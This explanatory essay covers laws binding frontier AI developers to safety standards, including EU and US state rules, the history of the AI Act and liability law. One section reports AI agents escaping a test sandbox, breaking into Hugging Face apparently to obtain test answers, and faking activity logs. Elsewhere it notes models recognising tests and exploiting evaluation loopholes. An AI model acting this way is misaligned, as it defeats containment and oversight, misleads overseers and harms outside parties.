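# Binding AI Developers to Common Safety Standards by Law

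## What does it mean to bind AI developers to common safety standards?

Binding AI developers to common safety standards means passing laws that require every company building the most capable AI models to take the same basic precautions against severe harm, and giving a public body the power to penalise those that don't. These systems are called frontier models. They are general-purpose, can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, and are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

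Until recently those companies decided for themselves which dangers to test for and what to do about the results. Twelve of them published or updated documents on this in 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, still described risk management in the industry as largely voluntary. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have begun to require parts of it by law, and some proposals in the US Congress would go further. Supporters of "binding standards" can mean very different things, from a duty to publish a document to a ban on releasing any model without permission.

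### How companies make a frontier model, and where a rule can attach

To build a model, a developer first gathers a very large amount of text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, and filters it, sometimes to remove dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the model processes this data while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), and several laws use a threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to determine which models they cover.

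Developers then refine the raw model in post-training. They train it further on selected examples and reward good outputs, alternating training with tests until the model performs as they want. Next, they connect it to other software, such as a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. The company may then deploy the model internally, for its own staff to use, or release it to customers and the public. Developers continue to update the model for as long as it is in service.

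Most leading companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, creating open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall these models, and users can remove their safeguards more easily, so a rule that applies only after release cannot reach every copy.

Lawmakers can attach a rule at any of these points, and most have started with release. California's SB 53, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report by the time it offers a new or substantially modified frontier model to outsiders. The statute also requires the largest developers to periodically send a state agency summaries of the risks from internal deployment, and it covers accidents after release.

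Some critics think release is too late for safety requirements to begin. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make developers take part in government testing before they deploy a model. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI prematurely, welcomed the bill but regretted that it required no disclosure before training or internal use. MIRI thinks a sufficiently capable system endangers people even before its developers deploy it. OpenAI has moved partway towards the same position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement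 learning, the reward-based part of training, continues. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's own controls under research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Compliance with rules that apply before release is harder to check, though. Anyone can see whether a public release came with the required report, but training and internal use happen out of sight, and outsiders know little about the models that companies run only for themselves. To act at those stages, a regulator must either rely on the developer's account or get access to the company.

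### The harms the rules address

Frontier rules mostly concern what US state laws call catastrophic risk, rather than everyday failures such as a wrong answer or a biased hiring tool. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for US federal law, lists four sources of such harm: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

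The worry about biological weapons is that a model could give a person with little training help that would otherwise require an expert. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out. It remains uncertain how much of an obstacle obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work would still be for such a person.

The case on cyberattacks is better supported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

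Loss of control means an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The evidence for this risk is more indirect. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss a dangerous capability before release.

Automated research is on the list mainly because AI that does research could bring the other dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare. It is also the danger that the law covers least. *Toward a Federal Framework* (August 2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and other frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that all the US bills cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that most also cover loss of control. None of them lists automated research as a separate risk. The European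 rules add other risks, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### Promises, standards, duties and regulators

Arguments about AI regulation often run together four things that different people write and that have different consequences when a company ignores them.

A developer can make its own safety promises in a safety framework, a document that sets out how it assesses severe risks, what safeguards it uses and when it would hold a model back. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI undertook not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. Leading companies also made joint pledges to governments in 2023 and 2024.

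A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to do or measure something. Standards bodies and public agencies write them, and companies may ignore them unless a law or contract gives them force. Two well-known examples are ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The term can be confusing because "common safety standards" in ordinary speech means a shared minimum of conduct, which a legislature can impose even if no technical standard exists. California's SB 53 takes a middle course by requiring large developers to describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards, without requiring them to adopt any particular one.

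A legislature creates a legal duty, and a regulator enforces it by collecting reports, asking questions and seeking penalties. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has this role for general-purpose models. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents. If legislators create a duty but give no agency the staff or powers to check whether developers comply, compliance again depends largely on goodwill.

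A company's safety promises can look much like its legal duties, as two OpenAI documents show. OpenAI maintains its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet its obligations under California law and the European code of practice. It also keeps the *Preparedness Framework* as its own policy, which has its own definitions and in places goes beyond what the law requires. Both documents describe tests, thresholds and safeguards, but they differ in what a public authority can do if OpenAI departs from them.

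### One requirement in five forms

Suppose lawmakers want developers to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI places a model in the middle of its three risk tiers if it gives a person with only basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. Lawmakers could leave this test to the company or back it with increasing degrees of legal force.

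| Form | What it means for the biological-weapons test | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The company announces that it will run the test and act on the result | Breaking its word; the promise carries no penalty of its own |
| Disclosure duty | The company must publish how it tests and what it found | Publishing nothing, or something misleading |
| Duty of care | The company must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, which would probably include testing | Carelessness, as a court or official judges it |
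| Mandatory test | The law orders the company to run the test | Skipping the test or failing to meet the rules for it |
| Licence condition | The company may not release the model until an authority accepts the result | Releasing without permission |

AI developers do sometimes keep their promises. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, and offered it only to vetted organisations. That September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But both decisions were voluntary. CSIS pointed out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic's decision, and that a different company might have decided otherwise for commercial reasons.

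California's law is the clearest example of a disclosure duty. It prescribes no biological test and sets no result that would bar a release. But it requires more than disclosure, because a large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. If a company commits in its framework to withholding any model above some danger level, it breaks the law by releasing one. The company chooses its own commitments and can later change them, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

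In September 2026, US senators were discussing a duty of care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. A duty of care is attractive because it names no test and so does not go out of date. As methods of testing for biological risk improve, a court or official can expect more of a careful company. The main objection is that it is vague. A developer cannot be sure beforehand what will suffice, and this may only be argued over after somebody has been harmed. California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that collective safety depends partly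 on developers "taking due care", but they imposed reporting duties rather than a duty of care.

Mandatory testing removes the uncertainty about whether to test. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, using their own staff or outsiders, and leaves the details to a code of practice. Anthropic proposes that US developers test for each of the four harms it identifies and publish a summary, with civil penalties for those who fail to run the required evaluations. A testing rule alone does not stop a company from releasing a model that does badly. Anthropic treats the power to block a model as a separate, harder question and offers legislators a range of options.

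The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to a licence. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* says it would require developers to submit their systems for testing on weaponisation and loss of control before deployment. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as barring a model from the market until it meets the bill's safety criteria. The bill's operative clause has a slightly different emphasis. It forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with the bill's obligations on developers, and sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Whether this is a true licence depends on whether a developer must get a satisfactory result or only take part in the testing. Licensing has had support from within the industry as well as from its critics, and OpenAI advocated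 it for powerful models in 2023.

One law can combine these forms, and their order in the table is only a rough guide to how much they constrain a company. A duty of care backed by large damages might well change a developer's behaviour more than a mandatory test backed by a trivial fine.

### Where existing frameworks agree

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills (two from California and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts), the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, the commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a transparency proposal from Anthropic. Four measures recur across them. Developers write a safety framework and keep it up to date, publish it (often with sensitive passages removed), assess the risks of their models, and take steps to reduce the risks they find.

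This agreement is real but easy to overrate. The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal are not binding, California's governor vetoed the more demanding of the state's two bills, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills had not passed when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. The drafters also did not reach the four measures independently, since many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in several of these processes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported the vetoed California bill and then chaired a working group on the European code. State bills also tended to lose their most disputed provisions before they passed. CSIS therefore treats the shared measures as a minimum that the parties could accept, and doubts that they are enough to prevent a catastrophe.

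The frameworks differ mainly in scope and enforcement. They cover different companies, models and risks, and set different thresholds for how bad an outcome must be before it counts. A single death can be a reportable incident under the European rules, while the US definitions of catastrophic risk start at dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage. On enforcement, Illinois requires an outside evaluator to check the developer's work, whereas California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used one. An earlier version of New York's bill would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state, but legislators removed that clause before the bill became law.

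## Why did existing law not anticipate advanced AI?

All the frontier frameworks that CSIS compared date from 2024 or later. Before then, a company building a frontier model faced much the same law as makers of other products: general product-safety rules, rules for sectors such as medicine, and criminal law. Much of this law applies to AI, and some of it works well. But legislators wrote it for products that do a particular job and for people who do wrong, and a general-purpose model fits neither category well.

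### Five assumptions in older law

Much product regulation starts from the purpose a manufacturer gives its product. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in treating or preventing it. The Food and Drug Administration infers this intention largely from the company's labels and advertising. A chatbot sold as a symptom checker may therefore need the agency's clearance. A general-purpose model that answers the same medical questions, along with questions on many other subjects, may not, because its developer never offered it for diagnosis. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation reaches somewhat further, requiring products to be safe under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". That test is workable for a product with few uses, such as a ladder, but almost any use of a general-purpose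 model is foreseeable, so inspectors have little guidance on what to test.

Product duties also tend to begin when a product goes on sale. Decision 768/2008/EC, the template for EU product laws, requires manufacturers to ensure that their goods comply when they first supply them in the Union. A faulty toaster still in the factory can hurt only the people there, and workplace law protects them. But a frontier model can do damage far away while its developer is still testing it, and thieves could copy its weights before release. The EU AI Act partly keeps the older approach by excluding research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

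Certification makes sense only if customers use the same product that inspectors approved. FDA regulations require the maker of a cleared device to notify the agency again before making any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under such a rule, a developer that adjusts its AI model every few weeks would be notifying the agency constantly. Customers also change the model by connecting it to new tools or training it further, and users discover prompts that bring out abilities the original tests missed. Congress loosened the device rules in December 2022 by letting the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. Such a plan suits a scanner whose maker knows which part of the software it will retrain, but is less useful for a model whose next version may have abilities that nobody thought to list.

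Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, which the law recognises only in people. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. Both laws can generally be applied to someone who deliberately releases software that then runs out of control. In 1991 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had spread across the internet, because he had intended the unauthorised access, even though the program did far more damage than he wanted. It is harder to apply these laws to a developer who intended no intrusion but whose system broke into a computer while pursuing another goal. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, a commentary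 by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in the law over whether releasing such a system negligently or recklessly should be an offence.

Product law assumes that a regulator can judge a product without relying on its maker. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets authorities buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. This works for products such as kettles, because each kettle is the same as others of its type. A regulator who buys a subscription to a frontier model gets the public version with its safeguards on, and the developer can change that version the next day. The developer keeps the more capable versions on its own servers.

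Regulators have dealt before with a product that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, although EU law already banned such "defeat devices". Researchers in the United States found the excess emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Frontier models are getting better at recognising tests, which creates a similar problem, although no engineer planned it. Outsiders also can't observe an unreleased model in ordinary use.

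### How the AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, required some other systems to disclose that they were AI, and placed almost no requirements on the rest. The Commission's *AI Act* page still presents these levels of risk. It calls existing legislation "insufficient" for the problems AI may bring, and gives the example of a person who cannot find out whether a system treated them unfairly when they applied for a job or benefits.

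Classifying systems by use is sensible for that kind of problem. A CV-sorting tool and a spam filter may run on similar software, but only the CV tool can keep someone from getting a job. The draft, though, had no good category for a model that could do both tasks and whose developer did not decide which it would be used for.

General-purpose AI models already existed when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a language model that could draft articles, translate and write simple code on request, in mid-2020. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the Commission that its proposal neglected general-purpose systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing the negotiations among member states, proposed that supplying such a system should not by itself bring a company under the Act. The duties would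 fall on businesses that put the system to a regulated use. In May 2022 France, the next chair, proposed instead that developers of general-purpose systems meet some of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, EU member states adopted their common position on the AI Act, which left the Commission to work out how the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models. CSIS describes the EU as having "scrambled to modify" the Act that year. That is a fair description of the pace, but the debate over general-purpose systems had begun about two years earlier.

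The model rules nearly failed late in the negotiations, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper in November 2023 opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They wanted the law to regulate applications, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that they hoped would compete with the American developers. In December 2023 negotiators compromised by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, with documentation duties for most developers and further duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk. The three governments partly got the codes they wanted, since developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The Act therefore regulates AI in two ways, based on what people use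 a system for and on how capable the underlying model is.

### Did lawmakers overlook the gap or accept it?

A defender of the lawmakers can say that nobody in 2021 knew what these models would become. GPT-3's writing was erratic, and a legislator who tried it would have seen little reason to worry about cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes a more careful version of this argument about 2023 and 2024. He writes that Anthropic could see by then that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed legislation could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company therefore supported disclosure rules first, and only later argued for mandatory testing and a power to block releases. Amodei has an obvious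 interest in presenting his company's past positions as prudent, but the difficulty he describes was real, and a rule written around GPT-3's abilities would have become outdated.

Uncertainty about the details is only part of the explanation, because lawmakers did not need to predict which dangerous abilities would appear to see that a model with no single purpose would fall outside rules based on purpose. Critics told the Commission this within four months of its proposal. Slovenia's text explicitly exempted such models. When France, Germany and Italy wrote their paper, they had seen ChatGPT and had a draft set of duties in front of them, and they openly preferred not to impose those duties. The omission in April 2021 may well have been an oversight, but from November 2021 onwards it is better described as a policy that some governments wanted and others eventually defeated.

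The choice is even clearer in the United States, where the federal government had a rule and dropped it. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model behave dangerously. The order did not require developers to pass any test, but it would have given officials information about models before release, which product law normally does not. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do so without Congress because the reporting duty had never been put into a statute.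 CSIS notes that the threshold still influenced state bills.

California's legislature also passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to undergo annual outside audits and to keep the ability to shut a model down. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, eight Californian members of Congress had urged Newsom to reject the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom objected partly because the bill covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. The Commission had followed the same logic in its original proposal more than three years earlier, when general-purpose models were much less well understood.

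This evidence rules out the explanation that lawmakers failed to foresee advanced AI. It doesn't prove that the people who chose to wait were wrong, since binding rules have drawbacks and, in 2024, most of the harms that SB 1047 addressed had not happened.

### The argument that existing law is enough

Legislators may also have written no special rules for AI because they didn't need any. In April 2023 four US federal agencies, responsible among other things for consumer protection, civil rights and employment discrimination, said jointly that their existing powers covered automated systems as they covered other practices. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the same law whether a manager or a program does the sorting, and the law against lying about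 a product also applies when the product is an AI model.

The theory behind this position appears in a 1996 essay, "Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse", in which the American judge Frank Easterbrook objected to treating the law of the internet as its own subject. He observed that courts have decided many cases about selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them, but that anyone who gathered these into a "law of the horse" would miss the general principles of contract, property and injury law that the courts applied. Easterbrook also thought that legislators err most when a technology is changing quickly. If they understand it poorly, they are likely to write their misunderstanding into a statute, where it may stay for decades.

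This argument is serious when applied to AI, perhaps more so than it was for the internet. General law, like a duty of care, contains no test that could go out of date. It needs no definition of a frontier model and sets no threshold for companies to stay just below. It also treats developers like everyone else. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face incident would make them read like a criminal indictment with a confession in it.

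The agencies' examples, however, mostly involve a business that uses AI on a customer, a worker or a borrower. In these cases a person has chosen the purpose, someone has suffered a recognisable wrong, and the technology is incidental. Easterbrook's principles work well there, but less well if the technology alters the facts on which a general rule depends, such as whether anyone meant to do the harmful thing. General law also applies mainly after an injury, through a prosecution or a claim for damages. People who worry about a pandemic or an attack on a power grid will want duties that apply earlier, although defenders of general law can reply that the threat of ruinous liability makes companies careful beforehand.

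### The Hugging Face incident

A case in July 2026 tested both views. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could attack computer systems. It had confined them to an isolated environment and turned off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task by itself, escaped from that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that the agents ran on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and seem to have acted without express human instruction.

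About 700 agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to lawsuit figures cited in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face notified law enforcement and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

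*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that prosecutors had filed no charges. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not look to the federal hacking statute "as the statute exists today". Elimu Kajunju, another lawyer Johnson interviewed, thought a company would find it harder to plead ignorance of what its agents might do after watching them gain unauthorised access several times.

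Courts have not settled the matter. In August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the same statute over AI agents that entered customers' accounts. But Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that those agents were acting for human users, whereas nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the statute to operators of AI agents.

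One civil suit uses state law to try to get around the problem of intent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-crime statute, which covers a person who "knowingly" gains access without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also rely on a provision of the state's Civil Code, in effect since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The suit offers only limited support for the view that existing law is adequate, because it depends partly on a new provision that legislators wrote specifically for AI. That provision removes a defence, but the plaintiffs must still prove that OpenAI knew.

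The new AI laws did not do much better. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" that covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met all of these conditions. In August an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had increased.

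State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nobody can test this now, and he was running for Congress when he said it. But the episode does show that a law written for frontier AI can fail to cover an event that its supporters would regard as an obvious example of the danger.

Europe's law more plausibly applied, but the AI Office did not gain the power to enforce it against model developers until 2 August, after the break-in. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Anthropic had disclosed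 that one of its own models had gained access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these events. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's duties centre on the market, so it would presumably be harder to apply to an incident involving only unreleased models.

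The strongest action so far rests on law that is not specific to AI. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, a wrong that the state's Civil Code has recognised since 1872. Neither claim requires proof that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

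The suit gives Easterbrook's followers some support, because the state could bring OpenAI before a court under an old, general rule when a statute written for AI did not even require a report. If the state wins, a judge could order the company to change how it tests models, which may matter more than the penalties of $2,500 per violation. But the suit came four months after the break-in, and no court has yet ruled on it. It also relies partly on the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, so a developer that had promised less might be harder to sue on that ground. And neither the general rule nor the AI statute had specified how securely OpenAI must contain a model before testing its ability to attack other computers.

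The attorney general has also had trouble finding out what happened. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These are allegations, and the two counts may use different definitions. If they are broadly right, the state learned of most of the incidents only because it was already investigating one that a victim had noticed.

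## How far can lawsuits and emergency powers fill the gap?

California's attorney general had subpoenas and a staff of lawyers to draw on when he sued OpenAI. A private person injured by an AI system would more often sue for negligence or under product liability, the two main branches of the law on accidental harm. A developer can be liable under either even if it has broken no AI statute. How far the threat of such suits leads a company to take precautions depends on what claimants can prove and how much the company can pay.

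### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to break into a hospital's computers, intensive care equipment fails, and a patient dies. To win a negligence claim, the patient's family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty to take care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this failure caused the death, and that the law compensates the kind of loss they suffered.

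The last step is easy when the attack kills someone, but harder for a business that only lost money in the same attack, because many American courts reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss.

Judges often decide whether a company was careless by using a rule of thumb that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution it did not take is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Nobody has a good estimate of that probability for frontier models. Courts also look at what is customary in an industry, but the AI industry's customs are only a few years old and were created by the likely defendants.

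The family faces two problems in proving causation. First, it must show that the patient would have lived if the developer had taken more care, and the developer will answer that the criminal could have got the same help from another company's model. Second, a criminal's deliberate act came between the developer's conduct and the death. Courts have often held that such an act breaks the chain of responsibility, but usually not when the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. Much therefore depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the crime. Developers have made this easier for claimants to prove by publishing system cards, the reports that describe a model's tests and capabilities. A company that has measured how well its model attacks computers will struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. One drawback is that a company that tests less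 leaves less evidence against itself, although courts also consider what it should have known.

In a product liability claim, the family must show that the developer sold a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. If the alleged defect is in the design, though, courts in most US states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, so much of the dispute is still about care. Engineers cannot identify the part of a neural network that is wrong, so claimants will probably focus on missing filters and other safeguards around it.

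Plaintiffs may also have to argue over whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of American law defines a product as tangible personal property, with some extensions. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book were not a product, but suggested that software which fails to do its job might be. A chatbot's answer resembles the book, while the program that produced it is closer to the court's example of software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the point.

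The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, counts software as a product, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while those already on sale stay under the 1985 directive. A court may order a defendant to disclose evidence. It may also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would face excessive difficulty proving it because the technology is so complex. These are large advantages for someone suing over an AI model. But only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so a power company or a bank could not use the directive after an attack. Developers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence.

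In September 2022 the Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to ease the burden of proof in ordinary negligence claims, including those by businesses. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National negligence law therefore still governs most claims outside the product rules.

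After Florida sued OpenAI in June, eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026 over harms that ChatGPT users are already reporting, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Whatever the merits of these suits, litigation is reasonably well suited to such harms because the victims are identifiable, similar cases recur often enough for courts to learn from them, and the defendant can afford to pay.

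### Harm larger than the company

None of that holds for a catastrophe. In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how companies behave when they could do more damage than they can pay for. Suppose an imaginary developer is worth $500 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. The developer can lose only what it owns, so it expects to pay at most 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion. If a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk, society would gain $8 billion from it, but the shareholders would lose at least $1.5 billion. However likely the disaster is, the developer expects to pay at most a twentieth of the expected harm, because its assets are worth only a twentieth of the damage it could do.

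Shavell also found that the problem is somewhat milder under negligence than under strict liability, where a company pays for harm regardless of how careful it was. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $0.4 billion and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it cuts the developer's expected payments from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. Under negligence, buying it meets the developer's duty and cuts its expected payments from $0.5 billion to nothing, so the developer buys it. This works only if the developer knows roughly how much care is enough, which a duty of care usually leaves unclear. The $2 billion precaution is still too expensive under either rule.

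One reply is to make developers insure themselves. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), submitted to a Californian working group on frontier AI, described insurance as a complement to clear tort liability, not a replacement for it. An insurer adds to the money available for compensation, and it can also demand safeguards or charge reckless developers more. If the imaginary developer had to carry another $500 billion of cover, its owners and insurer together would expect to pay $1 billion, double the earlier figure but a tenth of the expected harm. Even that much cover is optimistic. American nuclear operators, who have had to insure themselves since 1957, have about $16 billion available for an accident through individual policies and a shared industry pool, and federal law caps their liability at about that level.

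Gabriel Weil also makes a more ambitious proposal in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster. Suppose the developer has a 1 in 10 chance of causing such a near miss, 100 times its chance of causing the catastrophe. Damages of $100 billion per near miss would bring its expected payments back to $10 billion, and the company could afford to pay them.

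The arithmetic is sound, but American law would have to change considerably before a court could apply it. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. A court would also have to estimate how close a small accident came to becoming a large one. Experts would disagree widely about that estimate even for the Hugging Face break-in, which is a very strong candidate for such damages. Some disasters may also come without a survivable warning. Near-miss damages therefore seem more useful as an addition to safety rules than as a substitute for them.

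### Export controls on two models

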